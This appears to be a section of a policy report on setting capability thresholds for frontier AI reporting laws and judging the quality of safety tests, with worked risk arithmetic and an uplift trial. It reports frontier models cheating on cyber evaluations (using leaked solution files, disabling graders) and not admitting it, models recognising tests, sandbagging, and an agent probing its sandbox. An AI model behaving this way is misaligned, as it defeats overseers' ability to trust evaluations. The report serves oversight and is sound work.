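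Now suppose the government's risk threshold is 40 added deaths a year. Let *N* be the number of attempts, *q* the chance that each succeeds without the model, *D* the deaths per success, and *k* the factor by which the model multiplies the chance of success. The added harm is

*N* × *q* × *D* × (*k* − 1).

Setting this equal to a tolerated amount *T* gives

*k* = 1 + *T* / (*N* × *q* × *D*) = 1 + 40 / 20 = 3.

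The capability threshold is therefore a tripling, which at the growing stage means raising success from 2 percent to 6 percent.

Nobody can ask volunteers to grow a real pathogen, so the indicator has to come from a safer task. Suppose that in trials with a harmless organism, people reach the 6 percent threshold when their model scores about 70 percent on a written troubleshooting test. The score might be wrong by 5 points, and users might find ways to raise it by another 10 points after the model's release. Subtracting both from 70 gives a trigger of 55 percent. This margin will catch some models that are less dangerous than the threshold describes, but it will miss fewer that are more dangerous.

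### How far one guess moves the line

The count of attempts is probably the least certain number in the example, because people who try to make weapons do so in secret. In the table, only this number changes, by a factor of ten in each direction.

| Attempts a year | Expected deaths without the model | Expected deaths after a fivefold rise in success | Rise in success that adds 40 deaths | Matching success at the growing stage |
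|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 10 | 21 times | 42% |
| 200 | 20 | 100 | 3 times | 6% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 1.2 times | 2.4% |

With 20 attempts a year, a model could raise the chance of success at the growing stage from low to nearly 50 percent before it reached the risk threshold. With 2,000, it would reach the threshold by raising that chance from 2 to 2.4 percent, an improvement too small for any affordable trial to detect. The formula multiplies the number of attempts, the chance of success without the model, and the number of deaths, so a tenfold error in any one of them would change expected deaths tenfold. If all three were wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, expected deaths would be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

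An expected-harm calculation isn't enough to set the test score that triggers a duty, but it can require whoever sets the score to write down their assumptions. Once those are published, a biologist or an intelligence analyst can correct them. Uncertainty in the estimate also matters less for a reporting duty than for a ban. A report on a harmless model wastes perhaps $1 million, so an agency can reasonably assume the high end of a plausible range. Blocking the release of a useful model on the same pessimistic guess would cost far more.

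### The thresholds developers set for themselves

With no government threshold in place, the leading developers set their own. The most recent is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. The table compares it with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

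| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. Higher: replaces the rare experts a well-resourced team would need for a new weapon | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carries out the whole process without people | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
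| Cyberattack | No threshold in this policy | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of serious flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without people | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated research, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or could automate any Google team working on AI at similar cost |

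Anthropic and OpenAI draw much the same line in biology, between helping amateurs with known weapons and helping experts with new ones. Google DeepMind instead defines a capability by the expected harm that follows from it, so whoever applies the definition has to make the calculation in the example above, including a guess at the number of attackers.

An outsider with a test report could not use these capability thresholds to tell whether a model had crossed one. Anthropic states in its policy that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide this, and it relies instead on a written argument for each model.

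Anthropic's policy has no threshold for the cyber row, but it uses its own broad idea of catastrophe and leaves statutory definitions such as SB 53's to separate compliance documents. The company also puts strong cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2, the version of its newest model that anyone can use, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model, offered to organizations that apply for access for cybersecurity or biomedical work.

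Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the most numerical of its set, but applying it still requires judgment. Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each normally improve threefold a year, the combined annual gain is 3 × 3 = 9, and a doubled rate would give 9 × 9 = 81. The baseline is the fastest pace the company has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. Someone then has to judge whether automation plausibly caused the speed-up, which outsiders would struggle to do. METR, for example, could measure the speed-up in OpenAI's pretraining but could not determine its cause.

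The consequences of crossing one of Anthropic's thresholds depend on the threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that at the chemical and biological thresholds, the company commits to keep at least its existing level of protection, whatever competitors do. Those protections include filters that block dangerous requests, access controls, and security for the model itself. At the automated-research threshold, the company commits to pursue goals from its own published roadmap.

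That threshold also triggers something close to a reporting duty. If a model crosses it and the company's public risk report omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would consider important, the company must give a nearly complete version to an outside reviewer, who must publish comments. An agency could use the same mechanism, requiring fuller disclosure to an independent party once a model is found to have a specified capability.

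### Anthropic's biology decisions in 2026

Anthropic calls its two biology thresholds CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for new ones. Its 2026 decisions are the best public record of what happens when a model gets near such a threshold.

In May, Anthropic rewrote its CB-2 threshold. The old wording concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The new wording requires that a model could stand in for a world-leading specialist through the whole process. The July policy specifies that the team has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs, that the specialists number perhaps in the hundreds, and that the weapon could do damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic called the change a clarification and said the new text would "better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026).

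That may well be true, since the new text is much easier to argue about than the old one. But the new threshold also looks harder to meet, and the next major model came close. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In the same passage, the company wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model like that can fall below the threshold as worded in May, but quite possibly would not have under the earlier wording. A company that writes, revises and applies its own threshold will face this suspicion even when it acts in good faith, because outsiders can't rerun the decision under the old text.

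Later decisions followed the same pattern. In September, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching CB-1 (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). The same month, it judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2, with some uncertainty (*System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 2026). It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November.

The phrase "treated as" matters in drafting a law because a company can treat a model as dangerous without having proved that it is. If a duty starts only when tests demonstrate a capability, the developer has a reason to test weakly. Starting the duty unless the developer can rule the capability out rewards stronger tests, and this wording is better for reporting, where a false alarm does little harm.

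MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, found that Anthropic relied mostly on tests with human participants to decide that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. When experts and non-experts worked with the model, it failed to supply strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May. Because the decision wasn't based on a single score, a regulator that wanted to check it would have to bring in its own experts to work with the model.

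The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 but doubted that tests of this type would catch a step change in advance. In the invented example, such a jump could happen if a new model doubled the chance of success at the planning, material and growing stages at once. The overall chance would rise eightfold, although no single result would look dramatic. Tests also describe the existing model and give little warning about the next one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed the possibility that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale" as a limitation, though in its analysis of misaligned models, not in the biology part.

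A developer that tests before release would still find the jump in capability, provided the tests work, but its own staff may have used the model for weeks by then. Testing partly trained versions during a long run would shorten that delay, as would notifying the agency when a training run of record size begins.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* instead proposes keeping both thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes particular bottlenecks. Anthropic added protections with both thresholds in mind even though it judged that Mythos 5 had crossed only the lower one, so the real decisions concern models that fall between the two. Warning levels would suit a reporting law rather well. A developer could owe a short report for a model that triples success at one hard stage and a full report for one that does so at several,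 long before anyone has to agree that the model can replace a world-class specialist.

### A line the government keeps secret

The federal government took a very different approach to cyberattacks. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which created the voluntary national security review, directs a small group of national security officials to build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities. A model that meets the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not publicly define, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final designation. The government then asks participating developers for access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical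 infrastructure.

Officials finished the framework for carrying this out by their August 1 deadline, but Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that they would not disclose its contents. They had classified the benchmarks and thresholds, and they kept the framework itself private even though it was unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On October 13, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reported that the framework was still unpublished and that the public did not know which models it covered.

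There are decent reasons for some of this secrecy. A realistic cyber benchmark contains tasks that resemble real attacks, so publishing it could show a foreign government which attacks the NSA considers feasible. It could also let a developer avoid designation by training its model to fail the published tasks while keeping its other hacking abilities.

But these are much stronger reasons to keep the test tasks secret than to keep the capability threshold secret. The NSA could, for example, publicly define a covered model as one that can break into a well-defended corporate network without human help, and still keep its test networks secret. A foreign government would learn very little from that definition.

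A secret threshold makes it hard for developers to plan. A company that plans to release a model to partners on March 1 doesn't know whether it must finish by the end of January to leave time for a 30-day review. It also can't estimate how many of its future models will qualify, or use its own tests to check whether a new safeguard would affect whether a model qualifies. The three companies that saw a draft presumably know more about the threshold than a newcomer does, so the secrecy may also favor incumbents.

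The Federation of American Scientists objects mainly to concentrating authority in the NSA director, who would both set the standard and decide which models meet it. No outside technical expert could then catch a mistake. The director could set the threshold too high or apply it inconsistently, and neither Congress nor a rival company would see the evidence. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers do the assessments and the government make the final decision.

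While the scheme is voluntary, a developer can decline these terms. Congress could not simply attach penalties to the same secret threshold, because a company can't obey a duty if it can't tell that the duty applies. In a workable version, the duty would begin when the agency notifies the developer that its model qualifies, much as the European Commission can designate a model by decision. The developer could then appeal the finding to someone other than the official who made it.

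The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities. Going by the public description, a model that helped with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered. Days after the order, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who supported it, urged the administration to consider AI that improves itself without human intervention, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026).

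### A published hazard scale

Others want the government to set the threshold publicly. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others asked that government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. The letter doesn't include proposed standards.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal from November 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies agree on a set of AI hazard levels and the safeguards required at each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

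The proposal takes two existing systems as models. The Energy Department places nuclear facilities in hazard categories, largely according to how much of each radioactive material they hold. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention describes four biosafety levels, which match laboratory precautions to factors such as how easily a microbe spreads and how severe a disease it causes.

Companies now define their capability levels separately, so a reader who learns that one company's model is "High" and another's is "CB-1" can't be sure which is more dangerous. A shared scale would let an agency compare the two reports and let a developer see which safeguards come next. A scale with several levels would also include warning steps, which a system with only two red lines lacks.

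The nuclear comparison is weaker on measurement. An inspector can weigh plutonium, and the weight doesn't change if the owner buys new tools. A model's hazard level would depend on how well tests draw out its abilities, and it could change after release if someone gives the model better software or trains it further. Each model would also need a separate rating for each kind of harm, because it might be extremely good at finding software flaws but no better than a textbook at virology.

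Six months looks too short to develop all three hazard scales. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of another proposed federal framework, points out that the framework's most important requirements rely on methods that don't yet exist, including metrics for loss of control and for AI that improves itself. It predicts that building these methods will take several years. The same objection applies to the loss-of-control scale here. The biology and cyber scales could come sooner, because developers already have thresholds that agencies could adapt. It would probably be better to publish those two first and leave loss of control as a written assessment than to publish a third scale that means little.

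### Why fixed scores go out of date

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, shows how quickly a fixed score can stop being useful. When its hardest tier, which contains research-level problems, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and Epoch declared the tier saturated, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

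The FrontierMath gain averages about 6.6 points a month, although the revision means that the two scores don't come from exactly the same problems. In the invented biology example, the developer had a margin of 15 points between its trigger and the dangerous score. FrontierMath tests mathematics rather than weapons capability, but a model family that improved at the same pace on the biology test would use up that margin in a little over two months. That is less than the three months between the internal-use summaries that California requires by default.

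Soon after a cut-off on such a test becomes law, every serious new model passes it, including cheap ones, so it no longer helps an agency choose which reports to read first. Once scores approach 100 percent, the test also can't distinguish a model that barely solves the problems from one that could solve much harder ones. The agency then needs a harder test, and if it waits until that point to seek one, it will have no useful measure while developers build it.

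The capability threshold goes out of date much more slowly. "Helps a science graduate make a known pathogen" describes the same danger in 2028 as in 2026, whatever the test scores are. A legislature could therefore define the capability in words in the statute, and an agency could publish the current tests and cut-offs and replace them every six months or so. None of the American laws divides the work this way. The agency would need to keep the old results beside the new ones, so that a change of test couldn't raise the threshold unnoticed.

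Developers already revise their policies at that speed. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The best argument for leaving thresholds with companies is that no legislature could keep up. But some of those revisions changed the thresholds in a year when the company's models were approaching them. A rule that let developers propose new indicators but required an agency to approve any change in the capability would keep most of that speed.

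### Dangerous compared with what?

Every capability threshold involves a comparison, even if it is unstated. A model helps an attacker only if the attacker would do worse without it, and that depends on what else the attacker has. The baseline in Anthropic's CB-2 is a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. For help given to biology novices, the baseline in OpenAI's 2025 framework is the tools available in 2021. Fixed baselines like these make the threshold absolute, so a level of danger that was too high last year is still too high this year.

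The alternative is to compare each new model with those already on the market. This makes most sense when a free, openly available model is just as dangerous. If a company then withholds its own model, an attacker can use the free one and nobody is safer. Anthropic gave a version of this argument when it redesigned its policy in 2026. Its earlier policy committed it to reducing its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. The new policy states that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections might set the pace.

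However, a moving baseline has a serious flaw: it can miss a large increase in risk that builds up over several models. If each new model in the invented example made an attack 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the best model before it, a rule that requires a report when a model doubles the chance compared with what is already available would never apply. After four models, the chance would have risen by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 5.1 times, and expected deaths would have gone from 20 to 101 a year without one report. An absolute rule that applies when the chance reaches three times its original level would have required a report on the third model.

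Companies can also take turns truthfully claiming that their own model adds little danger beyond a competitor's latest release, while the total danger keeps rising. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the existing risk. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report. These rules are sensible, but they apply only to Anthropic and only while it chooses to keep them.

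SB 53 already leans toward an absolute standard. It excludes publicly available information only if that information can be found in a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can't excuse what its model reveals by showing that a rival's model reveals it too.

The absolute standard is the better choice for a reporting duty. An agency needs to know how dangerous the available models are in total, and even a report on the tenth dangerous model helps it learn how fast the ability is spreading. The comparison with other models matters later, when officials decide whether restricting one company would reduce the danger or just send its customers to competitors. Developers could include that comparison in the report, provided it doesn't excuse them from filing.

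Fixed baselines get harder to use over time. By 2028, a trial that compares people using a new model with people using only 2023 tools will need volunteers willing to work without software they use every day, and many will have learned their laboratory skills from that software. An agency may then have to estimate the old baseline from earlier trials, which is another reason to keep the results of those trials.

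## Deciding whether a safety test is good enough

The same model can score above or below a 55 percent cut-off on a troubleshooting test depending on which tools it gets, how long it may work and whether its safeguards are on, so the cut-off means little until someone decides how to run the test. Under the state laws, the developer makes those choices, and an official who reads the report afterward has to judge whether they were reasonable.

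There is little settled science for judging safety tests. In 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* pointed to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

### Five kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest type of safety test. Testers ask a model hundreds of questions, and a program or another model grades the answers. An agency can compare a dozen models this way in a few days. The scores show what each model knows, but not whether it can carry out a plan or whether a beginner could follow its advice.

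Agent tasks give the model a goal, such as breaking into a simulated company network, along with tools and time to work. In spring 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations. That is strong evidence because the model did what the testers worried about. A simulation may still be easier than a real attack if it leaves out the security staff who would notice an intruder. Testers also use agent tasks to study propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave.

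In expert red-teaming, specialists spend days trying to get dangerous help out of a model and then judge how good the help was. A virologist can spot a subtle error that ruins a plausible answer, or a useful idea that no question set would have covered. But the result depends heavily on which experts the company hired and how long they had.

An uplift trial randomly assigns people to work with or without the model and compares their results. It comes closest to measuring what a capability threshold such as "helps a science graduate make a known pathogen" describes, but it is also by far the slowest kind of test.

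Safeguard tests, unlike capability tests, measure how well a model's refusals and filters withstand attack. Their results can quickly become outdated. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak is an input that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. Any earlier safeguard test that lacked such an attack probably overstated the protection.

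### Why a clean result proves less

A model that breaks into a simulated network during a safety test has shown that it has the ability to do so. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or a confusing prompt. The model may therefore be capable of more than the test showed, and after release many more people will try to make it do the same, with better software and no deadline.

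A reviewer can learn more from a mediocre test when it finds a dangerous ability than when it finds nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of 1,000 models have such an ability, and that the test detects it in 60 percent of those models and wrongly reports it in 5 percent of the others. The test flags 180 dangerous models and 35 harmless ones, so a flagged model has an 84 percent chance of being dangerous, nearly triple the initial 30 percent. Of the 785 models that pass, 120 are dangerous, so a pass only halves the reviewer's estimate, to 15 percent.

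With better elicitation, the test might detect the ability in 95 percent of the dangerous models. Then only 15 of the 680 models that pass would be dangerous, about 2 percent. The value of a clean result therefore depends mostly on how hard the testers tried. The developer pays for that effort and usually hopes it will find nothing.

A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability is more convincing when the model fails at something easy. If it can't complete the first step of a ten-step attack, even with hints and good tools, it almost certainly can't complete the whole attack. AISI published a template in 2024 for using this kind of evidence to argue that a model has no offensive cyber capabilities. This argument gets harder to make every year because frontier models can now complete most of the easy steps.

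Positive results can mislead too. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations and by all five frontier models it tested (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most of the models did not admit it when asked. Typical ways to cheat include finding a solution file left in the test environment and disabling the check that would have marked an answer wrong. Cheating inflates the score, which under a reporting rule mostly leads to a needless report. It can also hide that nobody knows whether the model could have solved the problem without cheating.

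### What a reviewer should ask

| Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Does the test measure the ability that matters? | The questions cover textbook facts, but the threshold concerns hands-on help |
| Was elicitation strong? | The testers used one prompt and a small budget, and the score was still rising when they stopped |
| Did the developer test the final model? | The report names no version, or the testing ended before the last round of training |
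| Were safeguards on or off? | The report counts refusals as wrong answers |
| Had the model seen the answers? | It does much better on public questions than on private ones of similar difficulty |
| Did it know it was being tested? | Transcripts mention a test, and the report doesn't count how many |
| Can someone else repeat the result? | The report gives a percentage without the settings, the number of tasks or the logs |

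The most detailed international guidance on these points is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The network tells testers to define the ability they want to measure before they start and to explain how each task relates to it. It also warns that automatic marking tends to lead testers to measure whatever a machine can mark. For example, a program can easily check whether a model names the right reagent, but not whether a novice would understand the explanation.

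The third question matters because developers often test an earlier version of the model than the one they release. Expert tests take weeks, and training often continues until shortly before release. Testing an earlier version is reasonable if developers rerun a sample of the tests on the final one. The hosting service can also change the results materially, even when the underlying model is the same, because some services limit how much text the model can handle or store its parameters less precisely. The network suggests doing a small trial run first to check whether the scores roughly match those the developer published.

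A model with safeguards should be scored twice, once with the safeguards working and once without them. Suppose a model refuses half the questions on a virology test and gets 60 percent of the rest right. If refusals count as errors, it scores 30 percent, well below a 55 percent cut-off. But a user who gets past the safeguards would have a model that scores about 60 percent. A capability threshold should use the higher score, because the lower one reflects the product as sold.

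Keeping a test's questions private can reduce the risk that a model has memorized the answers. In 2026, NIST started a voluntary program that tests models on data they have not seen (Defense One, 2026). It begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so for now it will not reveal much about weapons or hacking.

To repeat a result, a second tester needs the exact model version, the hosting service, the test code, every setting, and full logs of what the model did and how the grader marked it. Even then the scores won't match exactly, because model outputs vary slightly with the randomness setting at zero, partly due to how servers group requests. A second score within the margin of error counts as a successful repeat.

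### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do, gives a developer the most room to produce a low score without saying anything false. Testers can raise the score by rewriting the instructions, adding tools, allowing more reasoning or more attempts, or training the model further on similar tasks.

Computing time is the simplest thing to check. AISI found in 2026 that raising the usual caps on an agent's compute changed its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve, and how fast the frontier appeared to be advancing. A reviewer should therefore ask for scores at several budgets. For example, a model might solve 40 percent of tasks at $10 a task, 48 percent at $100 and 56 percent at $1,000. If testers stopped at $100, the model would fall below a 55 percent cut-off, and the rise from 40 to 48 percent would be the only warning that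 they had not reached its limit.

The number of attempts matters just as much. A model that succeeds on 10 percent of attempts has about a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). For hacking, the best of ten attempts is often the fairer measure, because an attacker can see at once whether an intrusion worked and try again. For a laboratory procedure that takes three weeks to fail, the single-attempt success rate is more relevant.

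Testers can also overdo elicitation. If they keep adjusting prompts until the model does well on a set of tasks and then report the score on that same set, the score partly reflects their adjustments. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation. It recommends exploring on two to five tasks, tuning on 70 to 80 percent of the full set, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30 percent untouched for the final result. With 40 tasks, that leaves only 8 to 12 for the final score. The network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a developer with thousands of tasks can tune on a much smaller share.

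The reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the setup alone can change a model's score. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent in the standard one, according to figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). If a law set the cut-off at 80 percent, the setup would determine whether Astra fell above or below it. The setup can also change how companies rank. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent in the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), which is higher than Astra's standard score but lower than its adapted one.

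ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure anything dangerous, but scores on hacking or biology tests also depend on the setup. A rule with an 80 percent cut-off therefore has to specify the setup, including the tools, instructions, computing budget and number of attempts. A standard setup treats companies alike, but the score may partly reflect how well a model suits one piece of software. An adapted setup gives a result closer to what a determined user could achieve, provided that users can build or buy something similar.

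### When the model recognizes the test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would elsewhere, or hold back an ability. OpenAI has acknowledged that its newer models can often detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026) quotes the company's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which also reported more signs of such awareness than before.

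When AISI replayed an earlier cyber scenario in simulation, it similarly found that newer Claude models attacked less often than older ones but remarked more often that they were being tested (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The improvement may be real, or the newer models may just be better at spotting a simulation, and nobody can tell which from the attack rate alone.

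AI agents can recognize test environments more easily than the builders expect. In April 2026, AISI described running an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out which organization was running it, inferred a human operator's identity and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

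Test awareness undermines propensity tests the most, because a model that detects a test can pass it by behaving well. To fool a capability test, the model would have to get things wrong on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. That is a bigger step, but a law that attaches duties to high scores has to account for it.

Reviewers can ask how often the model mentioned being tested, and for separate results from those runs, which are fairly easy to provide. Suppose the model mentions being tested in 100 of 400 scenarios, and misbehaves in 1 of those and in 18 of the other 300. The overall misbehavior rate is 4.75 percent, but the rate in runs without a mention is 6 percent, which is probably the better guide to ordinary use. Even that rate could be too low, because a model can recognize a test without writing it down. AISI warned in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard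 problems without visible reasoning, so the lack of a mention is becoming weaker evidence that a model didn't recognize the test.

More realistic tests would help, but they carry risks. AISI explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it gave agents internet access in a cyber test to match an attacker's tools, then tightened that access after some agents acted against real systems. A more closed environment is safer but may be easier for a model to recognize as a test. Partly for this reason, OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use. An agency could ask how a model's behavior in the test compares with what that monitoring shows.

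### How many tasks are enough

Suppose a rule applies to any model that solves at least half of a certain kind of task, and a developer reports that its model solved 18 out of 40, or 45 percent, which is below the threshold. A standard calculation, the Wilson interval, gives a 95 percent range of about 31 to 60 percent for the model's true success rate. The true rate could be well below the threshold or well above it, so this result doesn't establish whether the rule applies.

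For a success rate near one half, the number of tasks needed for a margin of error *m* is

*n* = 1.96² × 0.25 / *m*².

With a margin of 5 percentage points, *m* is 0.05 and *n* is 384.2, so the developer needs about 385 tasks. Halving the margin again would take four times as many. Writing 385 good multiple-choice questions is routine, but building 385 realistic hacking tasks would be very expensive, and running 385 laboratory trials would be impractical.

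The rule could require a full report unless the whole 95 percent range lies below 50 percent, so that uncertainty counts against the developer. With 40 tasks, the developer would avoid the report only if the model solved 13 or fewer, or about a third. With 385 tasks, the model could solve up to 173, or 45 percent. A company confident that its model is harmless would have a reason to pay for the larger test, and one whose small test was inconclusive would file the report.

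Repeating each of the 40 tasks ten times gives less information than running 400 different tasks. If the model always solves the same 18 and never solves the other 22, the repeats make its score on those 40 more certain but add no information about how it would do on a new task. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST's guidance distinguishes between these two measures of performance, which require different calculations. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), who wrote the guidance, recommend statistical models that also estimate how hard each task is, which helps an agency see whether one test was easier than another.

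A developer can also get a low score by testing often and reporting selectively. If a model truly succeeds half the time, the chance that it solves 16 or fewer of 40 tasks (40 percent) is about 13 percent. Over five separate sets of 40 tasks, the chance that at least one score is that low is about 51 percent. Preregistration guards against this by requiring testers to write down their plan before they see any results and to account for every run in the report. They can still stop early to save money if they set the stopping rule in advance. AISI released a tool in 2026 that keeps running tests where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

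Tests of safeguards have a similar problem. If attackers try 300 times to get past a filter and never succeed, its failure rate could still be close to 1 percent, because a filter with that failure rate would block all 300 attempts about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). When a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. At a 1 percent failure rate, an attacker has about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries. The calculation also assumes that the 300 test attempts resembled what real attackers would do.

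### A trial with 153 novices

The best public example of an uplift trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured how much the models could help without them.

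The participants worked without human guidance in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Nobody told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each came from.

Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The 95 percent range for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so on this measure alone, AI access could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about two and a half.

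The range is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would take about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as the trial had.

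The partial results suggest a small benefit. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial ended, which is a reason to trust it less than the planned comparison, but it uses far more of the data.

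This is moderately good evidence that mid-2025 models fell short of the tripling in the invented pathogen example when novices used them. It provides very little evidence about trained biologists. The participants may not have got the best out of the models, since 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may be unsuitable as a worst-case estimate.

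The participants averaged 37 sessions each and put in more than 22,000 hours in total. The last session was on August 22, 2025, and the results were published on February 18, 2026. Most of the models had been released before the trial began in June, and the newest came out in its final weeks, so every model tested was at least six months old by publication. A developer that releases several models a year can't wait for a trial like this before each release. Requiring one would either stop releases or lead to small, hasty trials that detect nothing.

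A large trial is more useful for calibrating cheaper tests. Once a year, an agency or a group of developers could run one with several models of different strength and check how well scores on written tests predict what people achieve in the lab. The trial already run gives a reason to doubt the written tests, since models that outperform experts on biology questions did little to help beginners. It also suggests scoring every step instead of only the finished product, so that even a small trial produces useful data.

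### What existing standards require

Europe has gone furthest in defining what a good safety test must achieve. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it meets the AI Act's requirements. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the score reflects the model's ability rather than a bug, a leaked answer or a badly chosen prompt. External validity means that the result holds outside the test. The code also calls for testers to elicit as much from the model as realistic attackers could. It does not specify which tests to use or set a pass mark.

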